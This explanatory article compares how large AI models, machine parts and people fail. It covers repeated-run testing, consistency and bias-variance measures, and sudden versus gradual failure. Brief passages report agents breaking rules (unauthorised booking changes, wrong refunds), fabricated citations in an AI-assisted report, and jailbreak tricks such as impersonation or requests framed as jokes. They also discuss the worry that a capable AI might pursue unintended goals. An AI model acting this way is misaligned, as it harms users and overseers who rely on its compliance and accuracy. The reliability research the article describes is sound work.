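# How large AI models fail, and how to design redundancy and human oversight around it

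## How failures of machine parts, people and large models differ

Large AI models, such as the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, are trained on very broad data and used for many different tasks. Companies use them to answer customers, write software and summarise documents. Increasingly, companies also run them as agents, which work through a task in many steps, using tools and acting on other computer systems. All large models make errors, so whoever builds or approves a system around one has to add second checks, monitors, simpler systems that can take over, and people with the authority to step in.

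Most of the safeguards that engineers and managers have inherited suit either machine parts, which break, or people, who slip and misjudge. Large models resemble both in some ways, but their failures don't fully match those of either.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a claim of reliability means little without a definition of failure, a statement of the operating conditions and evidence gathered under those conditions. Failure is awkward to define for a language model. Pan and colleagues count a correct answer reached by invalid reasoning as a failure, but they count it as a success when a system detects that its reasoning lacks support and passes the question to a person.

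### Machine parts

The rate at which parts fail changes with their age. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a chapter of an engineering handbook from the US standards institute, describes a pattern common to a wide variety of mechanical and electronic components. Graphed over time, the failure rate is shaped like a bathtub. It starts high and drops within weeks or months, because units with manufacturing defects fail early. It then stays roughly flat for most of the product's useful life, when failures are random, and rises at the end as materials wear out.

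The failure rate, or hazard rate, is the chance per unit of time that a working part fails. If f(t) is the density of failures at age t and R(t) is the share of parts still working at that age, the hazard rate is h(t) = f(t) / R(t). NIST gives the example of a fuel pump that runs 800 hours a year and whose hazard rate rises with use. About 30% of such pumps fail within five years. By the same calculation, about 3% fail in the first year, and nearly 10% of those that reach the fifth year fail during it. When parts wear out like this, replacing old ones on a schedule is worthwhile.

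On the flat stretch of the curve, the hazard rate is a constant, λ, so the share of units that survive to time t is e^(−λt), and a used part is as good as a new one. Manufacturers often state this rate as a mean time between failures, which is 1/λ. *Reliability terminology*, a glossary from the chipmaker Texas Instruments, gives it in hours. Buyers easily misread the figure. A mean time between failures of 500,000 hours is 57 years of non-stop running, but the product may wear out in ten. The figure means that of 1,000 units running non-stop for a year in the flat part of their lives, about 17 will fail.

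How a part fails matters as much as how often. A pump that seizes or a power supply that goes dead stops delivering anything, and the people around it soon notice. A temperature sensor stuck at a normal reading goes on delivering output, and the output is wrong. This is a silent failure: one that produces no error message or other sign that something is wrong. (Computer engineers also use "fail-silent" for a part that stops sending anything at all. That is nearly the opposite case, and much the easier one to detect.)

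The classic protection against failure is redundancy, which means having more than one way to do or check a job, so that one failure does not decide the outcome. Suppose a part fails 1 time in 1,000 and a second, equally reliable part stands ready to replace it. If the failures are independent, meaning that one part's failure makes the other's no more likely, both parts fail 1 time in a million (1/1,000 × 1/1,000), a thousand times less often than one part alone. For components that must all work, NIST's rule is to multiply their reliabilities. A chain of 100 independent steps, each 99% reliable, therefore finishes without a failure only about 37% of the time.

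The figure of one in a million holds only if something can detect when the first part has failed. This is easy when the part stops working. When parts can give wrong output, a disagreement between two of them shows only that at least one is wrong, so designers add a third and follow the majority. The majority can then be wrong only if at least two of the three parts fail together, which happens about 3 times in a million if the parts fail independently.

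Independence is the more fragile assumption. Two pumps can stop at the same moment because they share a power line or came from the same bad batch. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when a shared cause makes several supposedly separate safeguards fail at once. If each part fails 1 time in 1,000, and one in ten of those failures comes from a cause that disables both parts, the pair fails about 1 time in 10,000. That is a hundred times as often as if the parts failed independently. Adding a third part that is vulnerable to the same cause barely helps.

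### People

People fail in more varied ways than parts do, but HSE, the British regulator of workplace safety, tells employers that human failure "is not random". The psychologist James Reason, who supplied much of the vocabulary, separates failures of execution from failures of planning in *Understanding adverse events* (1995). A slip is a sound intention badly carried out, such as pressing the wrong button or reading the wrong gauge. A lapse is a forgotten step. In a mistake, the plan itself is wrong, and the person does the wrong thing believing it to be right. HSE adds violations, which are deliberate departures from a rule, rarely malicious and mostly meant to get the job done.

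Different types of human error need different remedies. Slips and lapses happen when skilled people do familiar work without needing to concentrate, so more training does not remove them, but better equipment and procedures that tolerate errors can. Mistakes tend to happen in new or unexpected situations, where people apply a rule they remember from a similar case, and training does help with these.

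Urging people to be careful helps with neither. HSE's *Reducing error and influencing behaviour* (1999) describes a farm worker crushed by a reversing manure spreader on a farm where everyone had relied on everyone else to take care. The tractor had no rear-view mirrors, and the soles of the worker's boots had worn smooth. In *Human error*, Reason (2000) contrasts a "person approach" to such cases, which looks for the fault in the nurse or operator on the front line, with a "system approach", which looks at the conditions that person works under.

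Human errors also have a recognisable distribution, which Schneier and Sanders (2025) describe in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*. Errors cluster at the edges of a person's knowledge, so someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong. They increase with fatigue and distraction. They often come with doubt, since a person who is weak at calculus is likely to answer a calculus question with "I don't know".

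Familiar safeguards exploit these regularities. Casinos rotate their dealers because long spells at one task produce errors. Surgical teams mark the limb before an operation, and they count their instruments to catch lapses without relying on anyone's memory. Bookkeepers enter every sum twice. A second signature on a large payment works because another person is unlikely to make the same slip at the same moment, but it fails when the second signer trusts the first and signs without reading. Doubt is also a safeguard, because an unsure junior asks a senior before acting.

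### Large models

Training sets a model's weights, a very long list of numbers, and every copy of a given version uses the same weights. Ten copies checking one another's work therefore have the same gaps, unlike ten colleagues with different schooling. An error is systematic when the weights lead to it on nearly every run (one attempt by a model at one task), and a second copy will very probably repeat it. The closest equivalent among machine parts is a design fault in a whole product line. Pan and colleagues report that failures of agents built on the same model are correlated strongly enough that their reliabilities cannot simply be multiplied.

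Yet one copy of a model can also give different answers to the same question. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one according to those probabilities. An unlucky early draw can make the rest of the answer wrong. An error that appears on some runs of a task but not others is a random error. Setting the deliberate randomness to zero does not eliminate these errors. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues used that setting wherever the models allowed, and still found agents that solved a task on one run and failed it on another, for reasons such as rounding in parallel arithmetic and server load.

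Large models are hard to guard against failure because they make both random and systematic errors. Repeating the request is a sensible way to deal with random errors but almost useless against systematic ones, and it is impossible to tell from a single wrong answer which kind of error occurred.

Large models' abilities are also uneven in places where a person's would not be. Rabanser and colleagues broke the tools that agents depended on and found that most models handled this well. Many did worse when the instructions were reworded without changing their meaning, such as "end my plan" for "cancel my subscription", though a human clerk would find the broken tool harder to deal with.

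Large models don't get tired. They process the thousandth request of the day with the same weights as the first, so there is no fatigue for rotation to relieve. Mishra, Rao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems* that models do age in a sense, because the world changes. When slang changes, for example, a model that sorts social media posts by mood begins to misread them even though the model itself hasn't changed. This is usually fixed by retraining the model or replacing it with a new version. Unlike a repaired pump, a new version may well be better than the old one was when new, but the earlier test results may no longer apply.

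Language models can also be wrong in fluent prose, because their training favours probable text and a false sentence can be as probable as a true one. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025), which catalogues 15 ways such systems fail, stresses that invented content passes from one program to the next without any error signal. Confident wording makes this worse because it leads people and automatic validators to skip their checks, a tendency called automation bias in people. In an example from Pan and colleagues, nothing appears to break when a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and the technician follows it. They also cite a report that Deloitte Australia prepared for the government, which contained references to nonexistent works and a fabricated court quotation, apparently produced by AI. A language model that fails this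 way resembles the stuck sensor, but it can be wrong about far more than a single reading.

### Are the errors evenly scattered?

Schneier and Sanders argued that AI errors differ from human ones more in their weirdness than in their number or severity. They wrote that the errors come at seemingly random times and are spread evenly across subjects, so a model might be as likely to fail at calculus as to propose that cabbages eat goats, and it makes either error with full confidence. A business that has seen a model reason well about what makes a product profitable still cannot be sure it won't "forget what money is".

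They proposed two remedies. The first is to build models whose errors look more human. Developers already train models on human ratings of their answers, and they could penalise unintelligible errors more heavily than ordinary ones. The second is to build new error-correcting systems around the errors that models actually make. Having a model double-check its own work helps somewhat, but the model may also produce a plausible-sounding but absurd justification. A more promising method, which human employees would not tolerate, is to ask the same question many times in slightly different words and combine the answers. This works well for random errors but does nothing about an error that survives every rewording.

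The essay concedes that some model failures resemble human ones. Small changes in wording shift both models' answers and opinion poll results. Models favour names that were common in their training data, much as people reach for the first example that comes to mind, and some models lose track of the middle of a long document. Several tricks that get models to break their rules, such as posing as someone else or passing the request off as a joke, are ordinary confidence tricks. Others would not fool a person, such as spelling out a dangerous question in pictures made of typed characters. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) later supported the point about wording by reporting similar inconsistencies in people and models on everyday problems that differ by as little as one word.

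The claim about scattered errors described the models of early 2025, and the essay included no measurements to support it. Later measurements mostly suggest the opposite.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) rated test questions on 18 scales of what each question demands, and used the ratings to predict whether a given model would answer a new question correctly. The predictions were good across 15 language models and 63 tasks, even for kinds of task that were new to the method. They were possible only because the models' errors were not spread evenly over all subjects.

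Language models also tend to repeat the same kinds of error. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) derives 20 simple text filters from the errors that a small model, Qwen-7B, made when writing MLIR, a language for compilers. Three of the filters caught 51.7% of the errors, and one that only blocks three non-existent operators caught 35%. These results come from a small model writing in a narrow formal language, and a large share of its errors matched no filter. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) gathers similar findings from mathematics, programming and tool use, and reports that the same few categories recur across models. It finds that two error types account for 86% of failures on the programming test HumanEval, but this is weaker evidence than it appears, because one of the two, the assertion error, often shows only that the program gave a wrong answer.

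Direct comparisons with people are rarer. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 224 exam answers from high-school students and 224 model-written solutions to the same problems, then mapped the faulty passages by meaning. The models' errors fell into tight groups while the students' spread widely, the opposite of what Schneier and Sanders's essay would suggest. However, all the model solutions came from one prompt telling the model to write as a student, which may explain some of the clustering. The study also compares the variety of errors within a few mathematical topics, whereas Schneier and Sanders were writing about all of knowledge.

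LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, used puzzles in which the solver must infer a hidden rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. They wrote the correct rule for each puzzle as a short program, then searched for small edits to it that would exactly reproduce a particular wrong answer. They found such edits for about half of the wrong answers, both for people and for machines. Both groups tended to settle on rules that were too simple or that fitted only some of the examples. One puzzle required trying eight rotations and reflections of a pattern to find the one that fitted, but some people only mirrored it. The researchers searched only for rules close to the correct one, so the other half of the errors may still include many strange ones.

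Errors also cluster within single attempts. *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, applies several checks to each task. For 12 of 15 models, attempts that passed every check or failed at least four were more common than they would be if errors were independent. For leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, the clustering persisted on easy and intermediate tasks after adjusting for difficulty. These models resemble the calculus student, for whom one error makes the next more likely.

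The point about confidence has held up better, though not entirely. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their own confidence after each task, using 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Calibration has clearly improved. When recent models state 80% confidence, they succeed closer to 80% of the time than earlier models did. But a model that states 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, and its ratings still don't help anyone find the failures. On a customer-service test, the models' ability to separate their successes from their failures had generally improved. On a test of general research tasks it had not, and in some of the newest models it had become worse.

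The errors of large models have a pattern that a designer can look for. But experience of people is not a reliable guide to that pattern, and the designer cannot count on a model to signal uncertainty when it is likely to be wrong.

### Where the person stands

A human overseer can either approve each action before it takes effect, or let the system act by itself while watching and able to stop it or take over. Rabanser and colleagues attribute the wide adoption of coding assistants, despite their imperfect reliability, to people reviewing their work before it takes effect. They argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a useful assistant but still be unacceptable working alone.

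A supervisor has to notice that something has gone wrong, and a silent failure gives no sign that it has. HSE warned about this in settings without AI. It lists as a common pitfall the assumption that an operator will always be present, detect a problem and act at once. An approver, unlike a supervisor, is shown every action, but the wrong ones may look just like the right ones.

The table sets the three kinds of failure side by side.

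| | Machine parts | People | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cause** | Manufacturing defects, random breakdown, wear | Slips, lapses and wrong plans, more often under fatigue, time pressure or poor task design | Gaps and faults in the weights, chance in drawing the output, a world that has moved away from the training data |
| **Independence** | Good between separate parts, unless they share a power supply, a batch or a design | Fair between two people who check separately, poor if the second trusts the first | Poor between copies of one model for systematic errors, better between runs for random errors |
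| **Warning signs** | Often plain, such as noise, heat or a dead output; a stuck sensor gives none | Hesitation, "I don't know", visible tiredness | Few, since wrong text reads like right text; stated confidence helps on some tasks |
| **Repeatability** | A broken part usually stays broken until someone replaces it | Weak subjects stay weak; slips come and go | Systematic errors return on nearly every run; random errors come and go on the same request |
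| **Recovery** | Switch to a spare, then repair or replace | The person or a colleague notices and corrects; rest, training or a better-designed task prevents the next error | A fresh run can cure a random error; a systematic one needs a different kind of check, a simpler system to take over, or a new version and new tests |

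## Finding out whether a model's errors are systematic or random

You can tell whether an error is systematic or random by running the same task again. This matters for both safety and budget, because when errors are systematic, retries and votes among several runs add cost without correcting them.

### Running each task many times

The tester collects tasks that resemble the work the model will do, each with a way to judge the result, and runs every task several times. Each run should start with no memory of earlier runs and with files and databases restored, and should use the same model version and settings as the finished system. For each task, the tester records the success rate p, the share of runs that succeeded. The average of these rates is the model's accuracy, which is often the only figure published for a test. The spread of the rates shows whether the model's errors are systematic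 or random.

Two models can both be 90% accurate on the same 100 tasks but fail in different ways. One might always fail the same 10 tasks and pass the other 90, while the other has a 1 in 10 chance of failing any task on each try. Both score about 90 on one pass through the test, so a single pass can't distinguish them. After five passes, the first model will have succeeded every time on 90 tasks, and the second on only about 59 (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59), with most of its remaining tasks failed just once. If a task needs to succeed only once in five tries, the second model is better, because it will manage practically all 100.

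Rabanser and colleagues summarize the spread as outcome consistency, the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails at it, and 0 if the model succeeds half the time. The first model's outcome consistency is 1, and the second's is (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64. An earlier preprint of their paper contained a mistake in this calculation, so the later version is the better source for the formula.

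The score is hard to interpret without the model's accuracy. A model that fails every task on every run also scores 1. A model whose errors are all random scores 0.64 at 90% accuracy but 0.96 at 99%, so a high score does not show that a very accurate model's errors are systematic. One remedy is to subtract the score from 1 and divide the result by 4a(1 − a), the largest difference possible at accuracy a. This gives the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from chance. For the model with random errors and 90% accuracy, it is 0.36 / 0.36 = 1.

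Statisticians usually report the complement of this share, the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation that comes from differences between tasks rather than between runs of the same task. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends publishing it next to accuracy and compares two evaluations in which an agent is 73% accurate. In the one with a correlation of 0.66, the tasks separate fairly well into ones the agent can do and ones it can't, while in the one with 0.30, the agent's behaviour is unpredictable.

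A small number of runs makes a model look more consistent than it is, because a few runs of one task often agree by luck. With five runs per task, the second model would score about 0.71 on average instead of 0.64. Multiplying the score's shortfall from 1 by K / (K − 1), where K is the number of runs per task, corrects this for the test as a whole, but no correction works for a single task. A task that has failed five times out of five could still have a success rate as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. After twenty straight failures, the upper limit is about 14%.

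For the most precise estimate of average accuracy on a fixed budget, *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* advises running as many different tasks as possible with few runs each, and adding runs only when the tasks are used up. Classifying the errors on a particular task, however, takes repeated runs of that task. A reasonable compromise is to start with the pilot of two or three runs per task that *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) recommends, then spend the rest of the budget on the tasks that failed at least once.

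The same paper warns against pooling the runs when calculating a margin of error. A hundred tasks run five times each should not be counted as 500 tasks, so any resampling should draw whole tasks rather than individual runs. The paper also notes that the runs would not be independent if the provider cached answers. A model could then look perfectly consistent because the provider was returning a stored answer.

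Many agent tasks are graded with partial scores instead of a pass or a fail. For these tasks, *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) first counts how often a run fails outright, then measures how much the scores vary among the other runs. An agent that occasionally crashes but otherwise does consistent work needs a different safeguard from one whose work varies in quality from run to run, even if their average scores are the same.

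A faulty answer key can mark a model wrong on every run, which looks like a systematic error, so the tester should check the key before blaming the model. τ-bench, one of the tests that Rabanser and colleagues used, simulates a customer-service desk. An earlier audit had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, including wrong answers in the key and ambiguous instructions. When the researchers dropped those tasks, the models' accuracy rose significantly.

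### What repeated runs have found

Real models fall between the two imaginary ones. *EarthRecord* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on questions about changes in forests, lakes, towns and snow cover, which they had to answer from four decades of raw satellite data. Each model attempted 226 answerable questions three times. The table compares the results for two of Anthropic's models, the large Claude Opus 5.5 (89% accurate) and the small Claude Haiku 5.5 (62%), with what we would expect at the same accuracy if their errors were purely random.

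| Questions answered correctly in | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5.5, if all errors were random | Haiku 5.5 | Haiku 5.5, if all errors were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all 3 runs | 193 | 158 | 93 | 54 |
| 2 runs | 10 | 60 | 59 | 99 |
| 1 run | 3 | 8 | 24 | 60 |
| no run | 20 | 0 | 50 | 12 |

Opus 5.5's errors are mostly systematic. Of its 76 wrong runs, 60 were on the 20 questions it got wrong all three times. After the correction for the small number of runs, chance accounts for about a fifth of the variation in its outcomes, compared with about half for Haiku 5.5. Asking again would therefore help Haiku 5.5 much more often. Three runs are too few to show whether the errors on any single question are systematic, and Opus 5.5 would probably get some of those 20 questions right at least once in ten attempts.

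Even strong models make some of their errors at random. Among the six leading models in the study, 35% of wrong runs were on questions that the same model answered correctly in another run. One question was whether winters at a site had fewer snow days after 2013. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol took winter to mean December to February in one run and got the wrong answer, but used a longer season in the other two and got the right one. Across all the models, every run that used the short winter missed the decrease, and every run that counted from October to April or longer found it.

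A model can also fail consistently by refusing to answer. The study let models reply that the evidence was insufficient, and scored that reply as wrong on these 226 questions. GPT-6 Astra failed 34 of them on all three attempts, but on 25 of those it declined to answer every time. Systematic refusals are a nuisance, but they are visible, so the system can pass those questions to a person. They should be counted separately from systematic wrong answers.

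Agents that write software show a similar mixture. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is a web page on which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, tracks how long a task can be, in skilled human working time, before an agent's success rate drops to 50%. For an agent built on GPT-5, a model from August 2025, this time horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and varied on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If every one of these tasks had been a coin toss, only about 3% would have come out the same way all six times. A 50% success rate near the horizon therefore mostly reflects which task the agent received, and a buyer who knew which third a given job belonged to would often know the outcome in advance.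 (How success falls as tasks get longer is the subject of the next section.)

Repeated failure on a task does not by itself show that the model holds a fixed false belief. *MortarBench* (2026), a test of agents that process mortgage applications, pairs each question with two different sets of documents. Depending on the model, an error on the second set was between 3.0 and 10.7 times as likely if the model had made an error on the first. The paper concludes that the overwhelming majority of errors come from false beliefs, but the ratio alone does not justify that conclusion. Suppose a model fails at random, with a 50% chance of failure on a tenth of the questions and a 2% chance on the rest. The ratio would be about 8, even though the model fails no question more than half the time.

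Comparing the wrong answers themselves gives stronger evidence. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) tested six models that accept images by asking them to follow tangled paths and report a sequence of eight colours. When two runs both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence in 42% to 74% of cases, depending on the model. Independent errors would almost never match this often, because so many sequences are possible.

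Systematic errors can be confined to a very small set of inputs. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tried every permitted value of the numbers in templates for arithmetic word problems. Most failures occurred at a few values, and they became more concentrated as the researchers sampled more answers per problem, because the random errors averaged out. A model can therefore pass thousands of variants of a task and still fail nearly every time on another. Testers have to vary the input as well as repeat it to find such failures.

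### When the questions are easy

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) combines repetition and variation. The test, from Google, has 544 prompts that most people would find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The prompts come in families of four, and each family is built from one seed question. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants within a family, they averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Some of the other models did far worse. The gap between solving a family at least once and solving it consistently ranged from 8 to 80 percentage points.

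The stricter score does not separate systematic errors from random ones, because a model can fail a family through one unlucky run or by getting the same variant wrong every time. However, 73% of wrong answers involved visual perception, where longer reasoning helped much less than it did on text. That suggests a persistent weakness in reading images more than random errors, though only the counts for each prompt could confirm it.

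The 86% figure also doesn't estimate how often models fail on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five models from spring 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the test over the last six months. Some of that progress may come from the selection, which targeted the older models' weaknesses rather than those of their successors.

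### Reliability and accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues borrow a broader notion of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people. They divide it into four dimensions, with twelve measures in total. Consistency is whether an agent's repeated runs agree in outcome, steps and cost. Robustness is the share of its accuracy that the agent keeps when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the request. Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results. Safety is how often the agent breaks a rule, for example by changing a booking without authorisation, and how much harm results.

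The overall score averages the first three dimensions. It excludes safety because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would still have an excellent average.

The researchers ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five times on each of the 26 valid tasks in τ-bench and the 165 tasks in GAIA, which are general research tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose substantially while overall reliability improved only a little, with a moderate gain on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA. GAIA's tasks are more open-ended and may offer more ways to go wrong, but the researchers do not claim to know the cause.

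Outcome consistency remained low even for recent models, so agents often failed at tasks they had solved in another run. Across runs, they tended to choose the same kinds of action but in a different order, and their use of computing power varied widely, especially on GAIA. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less. The researchers suspect that more capable models can find more ways to solve a task, so their approach varies more between runs. Models trained to reason before answering were generally more reliable, but their reliability also lagged behind their accuracy.

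Their treatment of outcome consistency as independent of accuracy needs some care, because above 50% accuracy, a model that gets more accurate has less room to vary. If its outcome consistency stays at 0.70 while its accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, the share of variation that comes from chance rises from 31% to 47%. So when accuracy rises and consistency stays flat, a larger share of the remaining errors is random. The satellite results may seem to conflict with this, since the more accurate model's errors were more systematic, but the tasks and models differ. A designer therefore has to measure the model and tasks at hand rather than assume either pattern.

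The safety results were better. The newest models broke rules much less often on τ-bench. Most violations were of low or moderate severity, and the most common were wrong charges and refunds. These findings rest on 26 tasks and a language model acting as judge, with only one agent program per test, so they are better evidence that violations became less frequent than of how often they occur.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

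People have long worried that a very capable AI system might competently pursue a goal its makers never intended. Such a system's errors would be systematic, because it would keep failing in the same way. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether models instead fail more randomly as they become more capable and take on harder tasks.

They used a standard statistical identity, error = bias² + variance. Bias is the distance between the model's average behaviour and the correct behaviour, and variance is the scatter of single runs around that average. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, a task with success rate p has an error of 1 − p, which splits into a bias² of (1 − p)² and a variance of p(1 − p). Their main measure, error-incoherence, is the total variance divided by the total error. For the two imaginary models at 90% accuracy, it is 0 and 0.9 respectively.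 For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of this split based on the probabilities a model assigns to each option.

The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The tasks were multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about how the model would behave in situations relevant to safety, such as being disconnected. The study normally ran each question at least 30 times.

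The clearest result is that error-incoherence rose with the average length of a model's reasoning about a question. This held for every kind of task, and on software repairs incoherence rose with the number of actions. Questions that take long reasoning are usually hard, so difficulty might explain the pattern. To control for difficulty, the researchers split the runs on each question at the median reasoning length. The longer half showed much more incoherence than the shorter half, although the two halves were about equally accurate. Giving a model a larger reasoning budget through its settings slightly reduced incoherence for most of the models.

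The effect of model size on the mix of systematic and random errors varied. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors on all groups of general-knowledge questions. Their remaining errors were more systematic on the easy questions, while on the hardest ones the random share stayed level or rose, though that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models of increasing size to imitate, step by step, a procedure that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models grew, bias fell much faster than variance, so the larger models had learned the right target but still did not move toward it consistently. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

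Critics first objected to the word "incoherence". It ordinarily describes muddled reasoning or an agent working against itself, and the study measured neither. By the study's definition, a broken program that gives the same wrong answer to everything is perfectly coherent, and a model that almost never errs is almost totally incoherent if its few errors are all random. AI companies are also training their models to carry out longer and longer projects, which takes coherence in the ordinary sense. The critics therefore saw little basis in the study for conclusions about whether a superintelligent system would pursue a goal of its own.

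Hägele and colleagues accepted part of this. In a revised summary, they use the term "error incoherence" and specify that it describes the make-up of the errors, not their number. They also call its relationship with model intelligence inconsistent, but still hold that the measurements are evidence about how more capable systems will fail. The dispute matters less to someone designing safeguards, who needs to know the random share of the errors whatever it is called.

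The other objection concerns the comparison of long and short runs on the same question. Splitting at the median holds the question fixed, but some questions may allow a short plausible argument for only one or two of the four options and a long one for any of them. Long runs would then scatter more because of how the question is made, whichever model answered it, and the result wouldn't show what extra reasoning does to a model. The objection seems right, since the experiment shows that length and scatter are correlated but not that length causes scatter. The correlation is still usable as a warning sign, and a run that goes on much longer than usual for its task is a good candidate for a second attempt.

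### Does reasoning scatter errors or concentrate them?

A later study, *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026), appears to suggest the opposite. It used two Qwen3 models, with 8 billion and 32 billion weights, whose reasoning can be switched on or off. Both modes use the same weights, so any difference between them comes from the reasoning and not from training. Each model answered every problem eight times in each mode, on three sets of mathematics problems and two multiple-choice tests.

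Althoubi calculated a collision index, the probability that two wrong answers drawn at random from the same problem are identical. If n answers to a problem are wrong and nₐ of them give the answer a, the index is the sum of nₐ(nₐ − 1) over the distinct wrong answers, divided by n(n − 1). For example, if five of eight answers are wrong, and three of those five are "12" and two are "15", the index is (3 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (5 × 4) = 0.4.

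Turning on reasoning raised the index in all ten comparisons, typically by about 0.13. For the smaller model, the index rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on one set of mathematics problems, and from 0.65 to 0.77 on graduate-level science questions with four options. On the open-ended mathematics problems, reasoning also reduced the number of different answers by 35% to 57%.

Reasoning also made the models more accurate, so the two modes failed on different sets of problems. Althoubi repeated the comparison on only the problems where both modes had made at least two errors, and the index still rose in all nine cases with enough data. However, the ten comparisons come from only two models of one family, and several are uncertain individually, so the evidence rests on their consistent direction.

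The two studies are compatible because Althoubi compares reasoning with no reasoning, while Hägele and colleagues compare longer with shorter reasoning in models that always reason. Althoubi draws the same distinction for work by Ghosal and colleagues (2025), who forced models to keep reasoning after they would have stopped and found that the answers became more varied.

They also measure different things. Error-incoherence counts any change in the answer between runs, including changes between right and wrong, while the collision index uses only the wrong answers. If a model answers a question correctly on half its runs and gives the same wrong answer on the other half, its collision index is 1, the maximum, because it always fails the same way. But half of its error is variance in the simple pass-or-fail version of the split, because whether it succeeds on a given run is a matter of chance.

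Turning reasoning on may therefore make wrong answers more alike, while unusually long reasoning may make outcomes vary more. Confirming this would require taking both measures on the same runs, preferably with newer and larger models than either study used. A tester can compute both for a particular system from one batch of repeated runs if the log records each run's final answer, length, and pass or fail result.

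## Finding out whether failure comes suddenly or gradually

Repeated runs of one task show how often a model fails at it, but not how the failure rate changes as the task gets harder or longer. An agent that reads contracts might do slightly worse with every extra page, or it might do well up to 40 pages and fail on nearly all longer contracts. If the decline is gradual, a designer can choose how much reliability to give up for longer contracts, and staff will probably notice the quality slipping. If it is sudden, the system needs a fixed limit on contract length, because staff can't predict failure at 42 pages from good results at 38.

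An average can make sudden failures look gradual. Suppose an agent handles ten kinds of request, with limits of 10 records, 20 records, and so on up to 100. For each kind, the agent always succeeds below the limit and always fails above it. The average success rate across the ten kinds still falls gradually, by 10 percentage points for every ten extra records. At 55 records the average is 50%, because five kinds always succeed and five always fail.

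Whether failure is sudden or gradual also depends on what changes: the difficulty of the problem, the length of the task, how far a run has progressed, or the condition of the hardware the model runs on.

### Harder problems

Much of the evidence on how models fail as tasks get harder comes from puzzles, because a tester can raise their difficulty in small steps and a program can check the answers. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) tested 101 language models on freshly generated problems for 44 kinds of task. In arithmetic and sorting, accuracy fell roughly in a straight line as the problems grew. In Sudoku and N-Queens (placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another), accuracy held up to a threshold and then dropped. Models solved 80% to 90% of 4×4 Sudoku grids but fewer than 10% of 9×9 grids.

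Those two grid sizes are too far apart to show whether performance drops suddenly or falls steeply but gradually. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle can be made harder in smaller steps. The solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Most open models did well with three to five disks and failed completely with six or more.

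Testers can't assume that the largest problem is the hardest. In cryptarithmetic, where letters stand for digits in a sum, the accuracy of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS rose from 78% to 90% as the words got longer. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that the extra structure in a larger puzzle can help a solver.

How sudden a failure looks depends partly on how task difficulty is measured. Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. If a model gets each move right with probability p, it solves the whole puzzle with probability p^(2ⁿ − 1). At p = 0.99, that is 73% for five disks, 28% for seven, 8% for eight and less than 1% for nine. The success rate appears to drop suddenly when plotted against the number of disks, but it declines smoothly with the number of moves because the error rate per move is constant.

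In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) give the same formula but draw a different conclusion. They tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles and found that accuracy dropped abruptly, often by more than 50%, past a point that varied by puzzle. They take this abruptness as a sign that models rely on brittle shortcuts rather than follow a procedure. But a model that follows the right procedure with a small, constant error rate would produce the same drop in Tower of Hanoi. They also define the threshold as the point where accuracy falls most steeply. Even a gradual decline has such a point, so finding one isn't evidence of a threshold.

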